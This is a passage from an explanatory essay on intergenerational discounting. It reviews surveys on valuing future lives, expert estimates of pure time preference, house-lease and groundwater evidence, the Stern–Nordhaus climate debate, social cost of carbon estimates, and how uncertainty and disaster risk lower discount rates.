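Participants in all these studies decided about their own money or work. A student who took $16 today instead of $20 in five weeks bore the loss herself, and her choice doesn't show how she would weigh one stranger's pain now against another's later.

Better measurements wouldn't close this gap. Even a perfect measurement of a person's δ for her own wellbeing would only describe a preference, and she might think that preference mistaken. The savers in the Philippines gave up access to their money to stop themselves from acting on some of their later wishes. It would be odd for a government to use the impatience they were trying to restrain as its reason for neglecting people born in the next century. A government that wants to follow its citizens' values needs to know how they think other people's futures should count, which is a separate question that researchers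 have to ask directly.

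## What surveys, prices and resource use reveal

Since the early 1990s, researchers have asked the public and academic experts how much weight later generations should get. Others have inferred discount rates from house prices and groundwater use. The results range from yearly rates above 10% to a preference for people who live later, so a government that wants to follow this evidence must choose which results to use.

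### One life now or several later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 1,000 households in Maryland, 564 around Washington, D.C., and 1,000 across the United States by telephone. In one version, they asked people to suppose that pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 in 25 years, and that the government can afford only one of two programmes. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. A second question changed the number of later lives or the delay to narrow down each person's view. The table shows how many later lives the median respondent valued as much as one life today. The yearly discount rates assume continuous compounding.

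| Delay | Later lives worth one life today | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

Views varied widely. 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years. At each of the delays for which Cropper and colleagues plotted the answers, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

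These rates probably overstate people's pure time preference. In the Washington survey, the researchers asked those who had always chosen the present why they had done so. About 31% said that better technology would save people in the future anyway, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. So nearly half doubted that the later programme would be needed or would work, which is different from thinking that later lives matter less. Another 32% said that people should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference.

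The falling rates also resemble those in experiments with money, where much of the pattern arises because people find the comparison difficult. Respondents with high discount rates for money tended to have high rates for lives too. Over five years, the median rates were similar, at 20% for money and 16.8% for lives. These similarities could mean that people apply one attitude to all future outcomes, or that they make similar errors in both tasks.

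### How the question changes the answer

*How to measure discount rates?*, by Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, describes a 2003 study in which Shane Frederick compared seven ways of asking people to weigh present lives against future ones. The 401 participants discounted future lives more when they chose between two programmes than when they filled in the number of later lives that would make the programmes equally good. Frederick suspected that people asked to choose between 100 lives now and 200 later infer that they ought to discount, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask.

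Hardisty and colleagues found a similar difference with money. They asked people recruited online to compare a $300 rebate from their city now with a larger one up to 50 years later. With the hyperbolic formula, the median answers imply that a payment ten years away is worth about 12% of its amount when people fill in a number, but only 4% or 6% when they choose from options. Participants found choices easier to understand, and their choices better predicted real decisions, such as whether they smoked, so filling in a number isn't clearly the better method.

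In another of Frederick's questions, one programme would save 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and the other would save 100 in each of three generations. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) report in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* that 80% chose the equal split. Anyone who added up discounted lives would have chosen the first programme, even at a very low rate, while someone who counted all lives equally would have been indifferent. The 80% therefore wanted a fair spread across generations, which no discount rate expresses. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) found the same preference in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*. Their 101 students rated different ways of saving 24 lives over three years, and tended to prefer saving eight a year to saving all 24 in the first year.

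Graham and colleagues developed Frederick's question for a British government survey and interviewed nearly 10,000 adults face to face between 2013 and 2015. Respondents chose among three health policies that would cost the same and run for 30 years. The researchers replaced the equal split in a second version because they worried that people might pick it without much thought. The numbers are millions of lives saved in the respondent's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's.

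| Policy | Lives saved | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| B | 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
| C, version 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 54% | – |
| C, version 2 | 1, 2, 3 | – | 51% |
| No preference | – | 8% | 5% |

Each policy saves six million lives in total. If lives simply add up, any positive discount rate favours A, any negative rate favours B, and a rate of zero makes them all equal. No constant rate makes C the single best policy in either version, yet about half of respondents chose it. One explanation is that people don't want to leave any generation with nothing. But in the second version A and C are mirror images, so this alone can't explain why more than twice as many people chose C as A.

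Another reason, suggested by the wording, may be that some of the British respondents were favouring the young over the old, rather than later lives over earlier ones. If the policies run for only the next 30 years, most of the people they save in the grandchildren's generation will be children and young adults. Cropper and colleagues found that the median American valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving about seven 60-year-olds.

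Graham and colleagues also asked about policies to prevent disastrous floods, where the age of the victims matters less. Support for the policy that most helped the respondent's own generation rose to 29% in the first version and 32% in the second, while 40% chose C in both. The preference for later generations was weaker for floods, but most people still didn't choose the policy a discounter would choose. At the 3.5% discount rate then standard in British government, the present value of health policy B is just over a third of A's.

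The American and British surveys got different results partly because their questions were about different people. The American questions were about saving the lives of strangers at a distant date. The British respondents read about "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation", which may have made them think of their own families. They also chose among policies that differed less starkly than saving everyone now or everyone later. Neither survey measures what people think they owe to strangers born 300 years from now.

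### What the experts recommend

For a 2001 article, Martin Weitzman asked economists which yearly rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. The 2,160 answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Because each economist gave only one rate, the answers don't show how much of it comes from δ and how much from expected growth.

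Moritz Drupp and colleagues therefore asked 197 economists who had published on the subject about each part of the Ramsey rule separately, for horizons of at least a century. They published the results in 2018. The same team later sent the questions to philosophers and received 29 replies. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, compare the two groups:

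| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| δ, median | 0.5% | 0% |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share who chose δ = 0, the most common answer | 25% | 64% |
| η, median | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Social discount rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Social discount rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Share who would accept a social discount rate of 2% | 77% | All but one |

The means for δ are well above the medians because a few people in each group gave high answers. The philosophers' higher median η offsets their lower δ. With growth of 2%, the medians imply a social discount rate of 0.5% + 1.0 × 2% = 2.5% for the economists and 0% + 1.3 × 2% = 2.6% for the philosophers.

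Only about a fifth of the experts in each group recommended a social discount rate equal to their own δ + ηg. The economists' recommendations averaged about one percentage point below the formula's result. One economist attributed the gap to uncertainty, which the formula leaves out. Half of the philosophers recommended exactly the risk-free interest rate they forecast, although the philosophers as a group thought ethics should count for more than market returns.

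The agreement on 2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 15 of the philosophers gave any numbers and some questions received just ten answers. A statistical test on so few answers can miss a large difference between the groups. The philosophers who declined to give numbers may include those who most dislike the approach. One respondent wanted to replace discount rates with an index of sustainability, and others appealed to the rights of future people. Still, few of the experts who were willing to name a rate favoured a high one. Fewer than a fifth of the economists, and only one philosopher, would accept a rate above 5%.

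### Homes with an expiry date

Researchers can use house prices to study how people value the distant future without surveying them. In Britain and Singapore, many buyers purchase a home on a lease for a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years. Others buy the freehold, which lasts forever. The extra amount someone pays for a freehold instead of a 100-year lease on an identical home is only for owning it after year 100.

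The economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used this difference in a 2015 study of sales in both countries. The calculation has three steps:

1. Suppose that a home yields a rent of D a year, that rents grow at a rate q, and that buyers discount them at r. The freehold is worth D/(r−q).
2. In T years' time the home will be worth e^(qT) times as much. Discounted to today, that is e^(−(r−q)T) of the freehold price. This is the share of the price that a buyer with a lease of T years doesn't pay.
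3. If a 100-year lease sells for 15% less than the freehold, then e^(−100(r−q)) = 0.15, and r−q is about 1.9%. With rents growing by 0.7% a year after inflation, r is 2.6%.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found that 100-year leases sold for over 10% less than comparable freeholds. If buyers discounted at 5% a year, the gap would be only 1.4%. The researchers concluded that buyers discount benefits a century or more away at less than 2.6% a year.

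The calculation assumes that the two kinds of home are otherwise alike. But leaseholders may pay ground rent and fees to the freeholder, and homes with shorter leases may be in worse condition in ways that sales records don't show. If such differences caused 5 percentage points of a 15% gap, the same calculation would give 3.0% instead of 2.6%. The economists Backer-Peral, Hazell and Mian later tried to avoid this problem by following the prices of homes whose owners had extended their leases. Because leaseholders have a legal right to extend, part of the gap may also reflect what buyers expect an extension to cost.

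Even a perfect estimate would give r, the rate on money, rather than δ. With growth of 2% and η = 1, an r of 2.6% implies a δ of 0.6%, or less if part of the rate compensates buyers for risk. A buyer may also care only about the home's resale price in ten years, not about the people who will live there after 2126. That resale price depends on how much the next buyer expects to sell the home for later. The price still shows that markets can put a substantial value on distant benefits when somebody alive today can own and sell them, which nobody can do in the same way with a stable climate.

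### Groundwater

How fast farmers pump groundwater is some evidence of how patient they are. Pumping helps them grow more now but lowers the water table, so lifting water takes more energy in later years. In *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?*, Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner (2026) used satellite measurements and farm data to estimate the discount factor γ that would explain the pumping in many of the world's roughly 3,400 aquifers.

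In a simplified case, suppose pumping one more unit today brings a gain of 8 after the cost of lifting it, but adds 1 to the cost of pumping in every later year. The user should stop when the gain equals the discounted sum of the later costs. If the user stops at this point, 8 = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), so γ = 8/9 ≈ 0.89. A more patient user would stop sooner, when the next unit would still bring a larger gain. A user with γ = 0 would pump until the next unit was worth no more than the cost of lifting it.

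Greaney and colleagues found that in most places water is worth more than it costs to pump, so users aren't completely short-sighted. They compared their estimated discount factors with two benchmarks, one based on the Ramsey rule and the other on the long-term interest rate on safe government debt. The estimates were below the Ramsey benchmark in 61% of aquifers and below the market benchmark in 82%. Using the market rate would therefore justify more conservation than using the Ramsey rule, although people usually associate market rates with less concern for the future.

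For California's Central Valley, the estimated discount factor is 0.89, equivalent to a yearly discount rate of about 12% and an effective horizon of nine years. As in the fishing example, the estimate combines patience with the incentives of sharing, so the farmers themselves may be more patient. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer raises her neighbours' costs as well as her own. Greaney and colleagues calculate that farmers with the more patient Ramsey factor would pump just as much if they ignored 41% of the future costs because those fell on others. Pumping data alone can't separate impatience from the incentives of sharing.

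Many aquifers come within a few per cent of the benchmarks. Worldwide, the loss from pumping at the wrong rate is 2.6% of the aquifers' present value, or about $2.7 trillion. The typical aquifer is no longer shrinking, because users take out only as much water as rain puts back, but its water level is too low. Pumping less for a time would let it recover and make later pumping cheaper. For the same reason, a rule that kept every aquifer at its current level forever would do worse than the best plan. All of these results depend on the benchmark being correct, so they can't show which benchmark to use.

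### Following preferences or judging them

Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, calls people "descriptivists" if they set δ and η from individuals' stated or revealed preferences. "Prescriptivists" also draw on other considerations, including moral theory. In the debate over climate policy, Nordhaus gave more weight to market returns and Stern gave more to ethics, which largely explains why they disagreed about how urgently to act. Most experts in both recent surveys thought that both kinds of consideration matter, though some economists, but no philosophers, would use interest rates alone.

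One argument for the descriptive side is opportunity cost. A government that accepts a return of 2% when it could earn 5% may leave future people poorer than necessary. But as in the earlier sea wall example, the return on capital is the right test only for money that will be invested in any case.

The other main argument is that a democratic government should act on its citizens' preferences. Citizens give less weight to later wellbeing, so the government should too. On this view, an economist who sets δ at zero imposes a personal moral opinion on voters who don't share it. Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that the public seemed to agree with discounting future lives at about the same rate as money. By contrast, Hemel and Masur (2026) argue in *Valuing Future Lives* that US agencies should presume that future lives are worth as much as present ones.

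Citizens' preferences, however, don't support any particular rate. The median American's answers about saving lives imply an annual discount rate of nearly 17% over five years and under 4% over a hundred, while most British respondents rejected the policy that discounting favours. Market rates are an even poorer guide to what voters want, because they depend on how people manage their own money, and someone with £10 million to invest affects them far more than someone with £1,000. A voter may save little for her own retirement and still want the government to protect a river for future generations.

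Future people also can't answer surveys or trade. Someone born in 2150 can't outbid a farmer for groundwater or vote against emptying the aquifer. A town's citizens can decide by majority how to spend their own taxes, but their vote doesn't entitle them to poison the water of a town downstream. If discounting lets the living harm people who have no say, majority support doesn't settle whether it is right. The descriptivist can answer that the philosophers and economists who want a δ of zero are also alive now, and that future people didn't appoint them. This is a fair objection to letting experts overrule voters, but it doesn't show that the voters' preferences are justified, and experts can still try to persuade them.

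*“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that discounting also affects young people alive today. With δ = 3% and 25 years between generations, a person's whole life counts about twice as much as her child's and four times as much as her grandchild's, though all three may be alive at once. The effect is smaller if a planner counts only from today and ignores the years older people have already lived. At 3%, someone with 60 years left then gets about 1.9 times as much weight as someone with 20 years left, instead of the three times she would get without discounting. Of the young people affected, only the adults can vote.

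People also disagree about who should advise on the discount rate. Economists are the obvious people to ask about growth and returns on capital, but they have no special training in ethics, so Nesje and colleagues asked philosophers about δ. Members of both professions doubted their own qualifications. One economist wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number", and one philosopher wrote that philosophers do "not well understand social discounting".

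Mintz-Woo argues that choosing a value for δ or η is a moral judgment, but that knowing moral theory doesn't help anyone make it. He may be right about picking the exact value, since no theory settles whether a treasury should use an η of 1.3 or 1.4. Philosophical training is more useful earlier on, for example in noticing when a calculation counts the same reason for discounting twice, such as uncertainty or economic growth. An average of expert opinions is less informative about δ than about growth. Averaging many forecasts can cancel out independent errors, but on a moral question, choosing different experts may just change the answer.

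Several respondents in both professions wanted a political or democratic process to set the rate. Such a process could show citizens what each rate would mean for particular projects before they decide, which none of these surveys did. It could also separate what citizens want for themselves from what they think they owe to later generations. But everyone taking part would be alive today, so somebody would have to speak for the future people who will live with the result.

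## Climate models and the effect of uncertainty

Carbon dioxide emitted today will cause damage for centuries, while the cost of avoiding the emission falls on people alive now. When costs and benefits are this far apart in time, a project's estimated value depends heavily on the discount rate, which is why much of the modern dispute about discounting has been about climate change.

### From emissions to a present value

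Economists study the problem with integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the world economy to a simple model of the climate. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe the usual four steps:

1. Projections of population and income lead to a projection of emissions.
2. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
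3. Damage functions turn these changes into losses measured in money, such as the cost of poorer harvests or of deaths from heat.
4. Discounting combines the losses of all future years into one present value.

A modeller estimates the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide by running the model with and without some extra emissions in a single year. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the difference in damages, divided by the number of extra tonnes. If it is $100, preventing a tonne of emissions is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

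The fourth step uses the rate of pure time preference, δ, and the elasticity of marginal utility, η. Together with the growth projected in the first step, they give the discount rate through the Ramsey rule. Some models also search for the best climate policy. William Nordhaus's DICE, for example, calculates the emissions path with the highest discounted sum of wellbeing, so δ and η also affect how much the world emits in the model.

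If an extra tonne causes $1 of damage in each of the next 200 years, the present value of that damage is $67 at a discount rate of 1.4% and $18 at 5.5%. These two rates come from the best-known dispute in the field.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus preferred a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. As Greaves explains, critics soon pointed out that the disagreement came almost entirely from the discount rate. The table applies the Ramsey rule to each economist's values and to two mixtures of them.

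| | δ | η | Growth | Rate | £1 of damage in 100 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25p |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6p |
| Stern with Nordhaus's η and growth | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 1.8p |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5p |

η and growth account for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and δ accounts for the other 1.4. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether future people matter equally, although people often describe it that way.

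In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus put Stern's δ and η into DICE, and the best carbon tax rose about tenfold. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η until the model again matched observed market returns on capital, and the tax fell almost to its original level. A planner can therefore weigh all generations nearly equally and still recommend Nordhaus's gradual policy.

The evidence on η mostly points to values above Stern's. Greaves tests values of η by asking how much of a transfer from rich to poor could be lost before it stopped doing good. For people with £50,000 and £20,000, the limit is 60% with η = 1 and 84% with η = 2. British income tax implied an η of 1.97 in the early 1970s and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s, if the government meant every taxpayer to give up the same amount of wellbeing. Studies of how people insure themselves suggest values between 2 and 4.

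But a higher η doesn't always weaken the case for cutting emissions. The standard models treat everyone alive at a given date as equally rich, whereas climate change will do most harm in poor countries. With η = 2, a pound lost to climate damage counts 25 times as much as a pound spent on cuts by someone with five times the victim's income. A model that uses only average income leaves this out, and so overstates how strongly a high η favours delay.

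Nordhaus also accused Stern of inconsistency. If capital earns 4%, Stern's η and growth rate would require a δ of 2.7%, not 0.1%. This follows only if society is already saving the right amount, which Stern didn't have to accept. As with the sea wall, the return on capital is the right test only if the money would otherwise be invested. The proceeds would also have to reach the people whom climate change harms.

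### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern thought wellbeing should count equally whenever it occurs. His δ of 0.1% is the yearly chance he assumed that humanity goes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

One way to test this figure is against our species' history of about 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction had always been 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 10¹³⁰. Asteroids, volcanoes and other ancient dangers must therefore pose a much smaller risk, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation. Nearly all of the 0.1% would have to come from new dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. Given these dangers, a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a century isn't absurd, but no historical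 record can confirm it.

The exact extinction risk hardly affects the value of damage within the next hundred years. If the true risk were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, £1 of damage in a century would be worth 27p instead of 25p. Over longer periods, the exact risk matters a great deal, and so does the assumption that it stays constant. If humanity faced a 0.1% annual risk for one century and then brought the new dangers under control, reducing the risk to 0.001%, its chance of surviving a thousand years would be 90%, compared with 37% if the risk stayed at 0.1%.

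Events other than extinction could also make a climate project useless. For example, someone might invent a very cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Like the other uncertainties that Cowen and Parfit discussed, this one belongs in the estimated benefits of each project, not in δ, because the invention would make a sea wall or a low-carbon power station less valuable without affecting a store for nuclear waste. If a project makes extinction less likely, that effect also belongs in its estimated benefits, since a fixed δ assumes that the planner can't change the risk.

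### Later estimates

Stern and Nordhaus each chose one set of values. By 2020, Nordhaus was using δ = 1.5% and η = 1.45, and his best policy allowed 3.5°C of warming by 2100. That year, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues instead ran DICE with the δ and η recommended by each of 173 experts from Drupp's survey of economists. They also updated the model's science and economics, one step at a time. They summarised the experts' views both by taking the median of the 173 resulting climate paths and by running the model once with the median δ (0.5%) and the median η (1).

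| Updates, each added to the ones above | Nordhaus's discounting | Median of the experts' paths | Median δ and η |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |
| Climate science and larger damages | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |

The new climate science lowered the best temperature by half a degree. A new damage function, which put the loss from 3°C of warming at 6.7% of world output instead of 2.1%, lowered it by a further 0.8 degrees. Changing the discounting lowers the best temperature by 0.5 or 1.1 degrees in the original model, but by only 0.2 or 0.5 degrees after these two updates. Stern's conclusion therefore no longer depends on his discount rate. With all the updates, the best policy keeps warming within 2°C under about three-quarters of the experts' views. *How Climate Economics supports the Paris agreement temperature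 targets*, from the American environmental group EDF, reports that the other updates double the social cost of carbon in 2020 even with Nordhaus's discounting.

Rennert and colleagues separated the causes of a much larger change in the social cost of carbon. They started from DICE's estimate of $44 per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2020 dollars:

| Change | Estimate | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
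| Newer climate model and economic projections, with a 3% rate | $59 | 11% |
| Newer estimates of damages | $80 | 15% |
| Lower discount rate, 2% instead of 3% | $185 | 74% |

The 74% depends partly on the order of the steps. The lower rate multiplied the estimate by 2.3. Applied to the original $44, the same factor would have added about $58, or 41% of the total increase. The lower rate is the largest single cause in either order. The estimate is $118 at a rate of 2.5% and $308 at 1.5%. Critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, got $119 when they ran the model at 2.5%, according to Resources' *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm*.

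Rennert and colleagues based their 2% rate on recent interest rates and the experts' median answer rather than on moral grounds, and then set δ at 0.2% and η at 1.24 to fit it. Their 3% rate corresponds to a δ of 0.8% and an η of 1.57, so more than half of the fall from 3% to 2% comes from δ. The model counts only losses from deaths, agriculture, energy use and sea-level rise. Sea-level rise adds just $2 of the $185, partly because most of its damage happens so late that discounting makes it small.

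Published estimates of the social cost of carbon still vary widely. Tol (2024), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, puts the central estimate at around $200 per tonne of carbon, or about $55 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and names δ and η among the key assumptions. He also finds that researchers' tendency to publish and cite high estimates has pushed the figure up. But the experts surveyed by Frances Moore and her colleagues believe published estimates are too low, partly because of their discount rates. Moore's team adjusted the literature to match the experts' views and got an average of $284 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a range of $32 to $874.

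In *Meta-emulation* (2025), replacing the values of δ in the literature with those of the surveyed economists raises the median estimate by $21 per tonne of carbon (about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide). But one large collection of evidence on η suggests higher values than most models use, and adopting those would lower the median by $52 per tonne of carbon (about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

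The newest large revision to the social cost of carbon came from counting damage to the oceans, not from changing the discount rate. Researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added $46.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide for this damage, which raised their total from $51 to $97.20 (Good Morning America, *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*, 2026). Such revisions now have less influence on US federal policy because a presidential order has told agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations (Kemp and Van Doren, *How Should We Value the Future?*, 2025).

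### Averaging over an unknown rate

All these estimates depend on economic growth over several centuries, which nobody can predict. In Rennert and colleagues' projections, average growth per person up to 2300 has a median of 0.88% a year, with a 5% chance of being below 0.17% and a 5% chance of being above 2.7%. With their δ and η, the median growth rate gives a discount rate of 1.3%, which makes a dollar of damage in 2300 worth about 3 cents today. Growth of 0.17% gives a discount rate of 0.4% and a value of about 32 cents, while growth of 2.7% gives a discount rate of 3.5% and a value of less than a hundredth of a cent.

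In 1998, Martin Weitzman argued that an analyst who doesn't know the right discount rate should average the possible discount factors, not the rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever, the equivalent rate falls towards 1% as the horizon gets longer. The arithmetic is the same as for the group whose two members discount at those rates.

Greaves describes how Christian Gollier got the opposite result in 2004 from the same starting point. He asked what today's cost would be worth in the future if the money were invested, rather than what a future benefit is worth today. That means averaging the growth of an investment, and the 7% case soon dominates the average.

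| Years ahead | Weitzman's rate | Gollier's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1.35% | 6.6% |

Suppose a project costs £5 now and pays £100 in a century. Under Weitzman's method, the £100 is worth £18.50 today, so the project is good. Under Gollier's method, the £5 would grow to either £13.50 or £4,339, an average of £2,176, so the project is terrible. The two methods always agree when the discount rate is known, and neither is obviously wrong.

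The puzzle arises because both methods add up pounds without accounting for how much good a pound does in each case. Suppose that η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, and that society saves the right amount whichever rate turns out to be true. By the Ramsey rule, consumption then grows at about 0.9% a year if capital earns 1% and 6.9% if it earns 7%.

1. If the return is 1%, people in a century consume about 2.4 times as much as today. The project leaves them £86.50 better off than investing the £5 would. A pound does 1/2.4 as much good for them as it does today, so the gain is equivalent to about £35 today.
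2. If the return is 7%, they consume about 785 times as much as today. The project leaves them £4,239 worse off, but a pound does only 1/785 as much good for them, so the loss is equivalent to about £5.
3. The two cases are equally likely, so on average the project does good.

The huge sums that account for most of Gollier's average go to people so rich that the money benefits them very little. Weitzman's method is exactly right in this example because, with η = 1, people consume the same amount today whatever the return, so giving up a pound today reduces their welfare by the same amount in both cases. Gollier's method would be right if people in a century were equally well off in both cases, which would require the present generation to consume the whole benefit of a higher return. With other values of η neither method is exact, but Greaves reports wide agreement among economists that something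 like Weitzman's conclusion is correct.

The decline in the discount rate also requires the uncertainty to last. If the rate were drawn independently each year, with an equal chance of 1% and 7%, high and low years would average out and the equivalent rate would be 3.9% at every horizon. A declining discount rate is appropriate only if growth or returns could stay low for a very long time. Economists therefore study how long past changes in interest rates lasted.

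Like any declining discount rate, Weitzman's can lead a government to make plans it later abandons. This is reasonable if the government is responding to new information, for example if it cancels a project after discovering thirty years later that the true rate is 7%. But if it has learned nothing and restarts the same declining schedule from the new date, its choices are inconsistent over time in the same way as a hyperbolic discounter's.

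Weitzman's 2001 article applied this method to the rates from his survey of economists, as if one of them were correct and nobody knew which. This is reasonable where economists disagree about future growth, but more doubtful where they disagree about δ, since no future evidence will settle whether later wellbeing matters less. Some philosophers would still average over moral views, weighted by how likely each seems, but Greaves knows of no detailed attempt to apply this to discounting.

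### Precaution against disasters

Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate even when δ and η are known, because a bad outcome raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by more than an equally large good outcome reduces it. Suppose δ = 0 and η = 2, and people in a century are equally likely to be as rich as today or four times as rich. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1 in the poor case and 1/16 in the rich case, or 0.53 on average. If people were certain to be 2.5 times as rich, the average of the two cases, it would be worth only 0.16. Uncertainty therefore reduces the yearly discount rate from 1.8% to 0.6%.

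If growth varies randomly from year to year around a known average, with a standard deviation of σ, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η+1)σ².

With η = 2 and σ = 3%, the last term lowers the discount rate by 0.27 percentage points at every horizon. When the average growth rate is also unknown, the effect is much larger and increases with the horizon.

These rates are for a benefit of the same size in every case. Climate damage may be larger in some cases than in others, and this changes the result. In the example with two equally likely levels of wealth, suppose cutting emissions prevents a loss of 4 units in one case and 1 unit in the other:

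| Benefit of cutting emissions | Yearly discount rate for the average benefit |
|---|---|
| 4 units if people are rich, 1 if they are poor | 1.4% |
| The same in both cases | 0.6% |
| 1 unit if people are rich, 4 if they are poor | 0.2% |

A richer world has more property to damage and probably higher emissions, which supports a higher discount rate. But if climate change might make people poor, cutting emissions works like insurance, and a lower rate is correct. A single discount rate for all climate policies does not account for this difference.

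Rare disasters strengthen the case for precaution. With δ = 0.5%, η = 2 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4.5%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster that permanently reduces consumption by 40%. An extra unit of consumption would do 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as much good after such a disaster. This possibility raises the expected value of a unit next year by about 1.8%, so the discount rate falls to about 2.7%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) examine this effect separately from the effect of disasters on risky projects. The lower rate isn't appropriate for a project that would fail in a disaster, such as a toll road that nobody could then afford to use.

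The risk of extinction and the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors move the discount rate in opposite directions. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction raises Stern's rate by 0.1 percentage points, because there may be nobody left to benefit. With η = 1, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 90% of consumption lowers the rate by 0.9 points, because the survivors would badly need help. An analyst who adds "catastrophic risk" to the discount rate without considering whether anyone would survive can therefore adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

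In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate, but he thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually admitted. He saw the chance of ruin as a better reason for early action than Stern's weighing of ordinary gains and losses. He later showed that if the probability of extreme losses doesn't fall fast enough as the losses grow, the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this would justify giving up almost everything today for a tiny guaranteed benefit later. The value is infinite because the model assumes that wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. It becomes finite if the model limits how bad an outcome can be, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on that limit.

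Such calculations also need probabilities that climate scientists may be unable to supply. Greaves surveys alternatives for when they can't. One is to calculate a policy's expected result under each reasonable set of probabilities and judge the policy by the worst result. If experts put the chance of a collapsing ice sheet anywhere between 1% and 20%, a planner who follows this rule judges doing nothing as if the chance were 20%. This favours precaution, but it can also lead a planner to ignore good evidence that the chance is nearer 1%.

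Discounting becomes unreliable when the change being assessed is very large. The Ramsey rule applies to projects too small to change economic growth. If unchecked warming turned growth of 1.3% a year into a decline of 0.5% a year, Stern's values would give a discount rate of −0.4%, and £1 of damage in a century would count as about £1.49 today. An analyst who applies a rate based on steady growth to a possible collapse has assumed that the collapse won't happen. To choose between such different futures, the analyst has to compare total wellbeing in each.

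### Why distant estimates are so sensitive

Nordhaus used an example to show how much Stern's results depend on the distant future. Suppose scientists discover that a quirk in the climate will cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year from about 2200 onwards, forever. He asked how much of one year's consumption would be worth giving up now to prevent it. With η = 1, losing a given percentage of consumption is equally bad at any level of wealth, so growth drops out of the calculation and only δ matters. The total loss is 0.001 × e^(−200δ)/δ, and giving up a share k of this year's consumption costs −ln(1−k). Setting the two equal gives these results:

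| δ | Share of this year's consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 1.5% | 0.3% |

Nordhaus considered the 56% absurd. Someone who counts all generations equally could reply that a permanent loss is very large when added up over thousands of years. But the figure halves if δ rises by a tenth of a percentage point, and the evidence for a 0.1% risk of extinction isn't nearly good enough to rule out 0.2% or 0.01%. Accepting the figure also requires confidence that the quirk will still be causing damage, unfixed, in the year 3000. Nordhaus calculated that more than half the damage in Stern's approach occurs after 2800.

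Averaging over possible rates, as Weitzman proposed, doesn't remove this sensitivity. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the right rate is 4% and gives a 1% chance to a rate of 0.1%. A benefit 500 years away then has a weight of about 0.006, which is two million times its weight if the rate were certain to be 4%. Almost all of that weight comes from the 1% chance. Raising that chance to 2% doubles the value of the benefit, and the analyst could not use any data on interest rates or growth to determine which figure is right.

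## What governments do

Treasuries have to choose between roads, hospitals and flood defences now, even though economists disagree about growth in 2300 and philosophers disagree about δ, the rate of pure time preference. Ministers can compare the proposals only if every department discounts in the same way. Britain is a useful case because its Treasury has long explained how it calculates its discount rate, and it changed that rate in autumn 2026.

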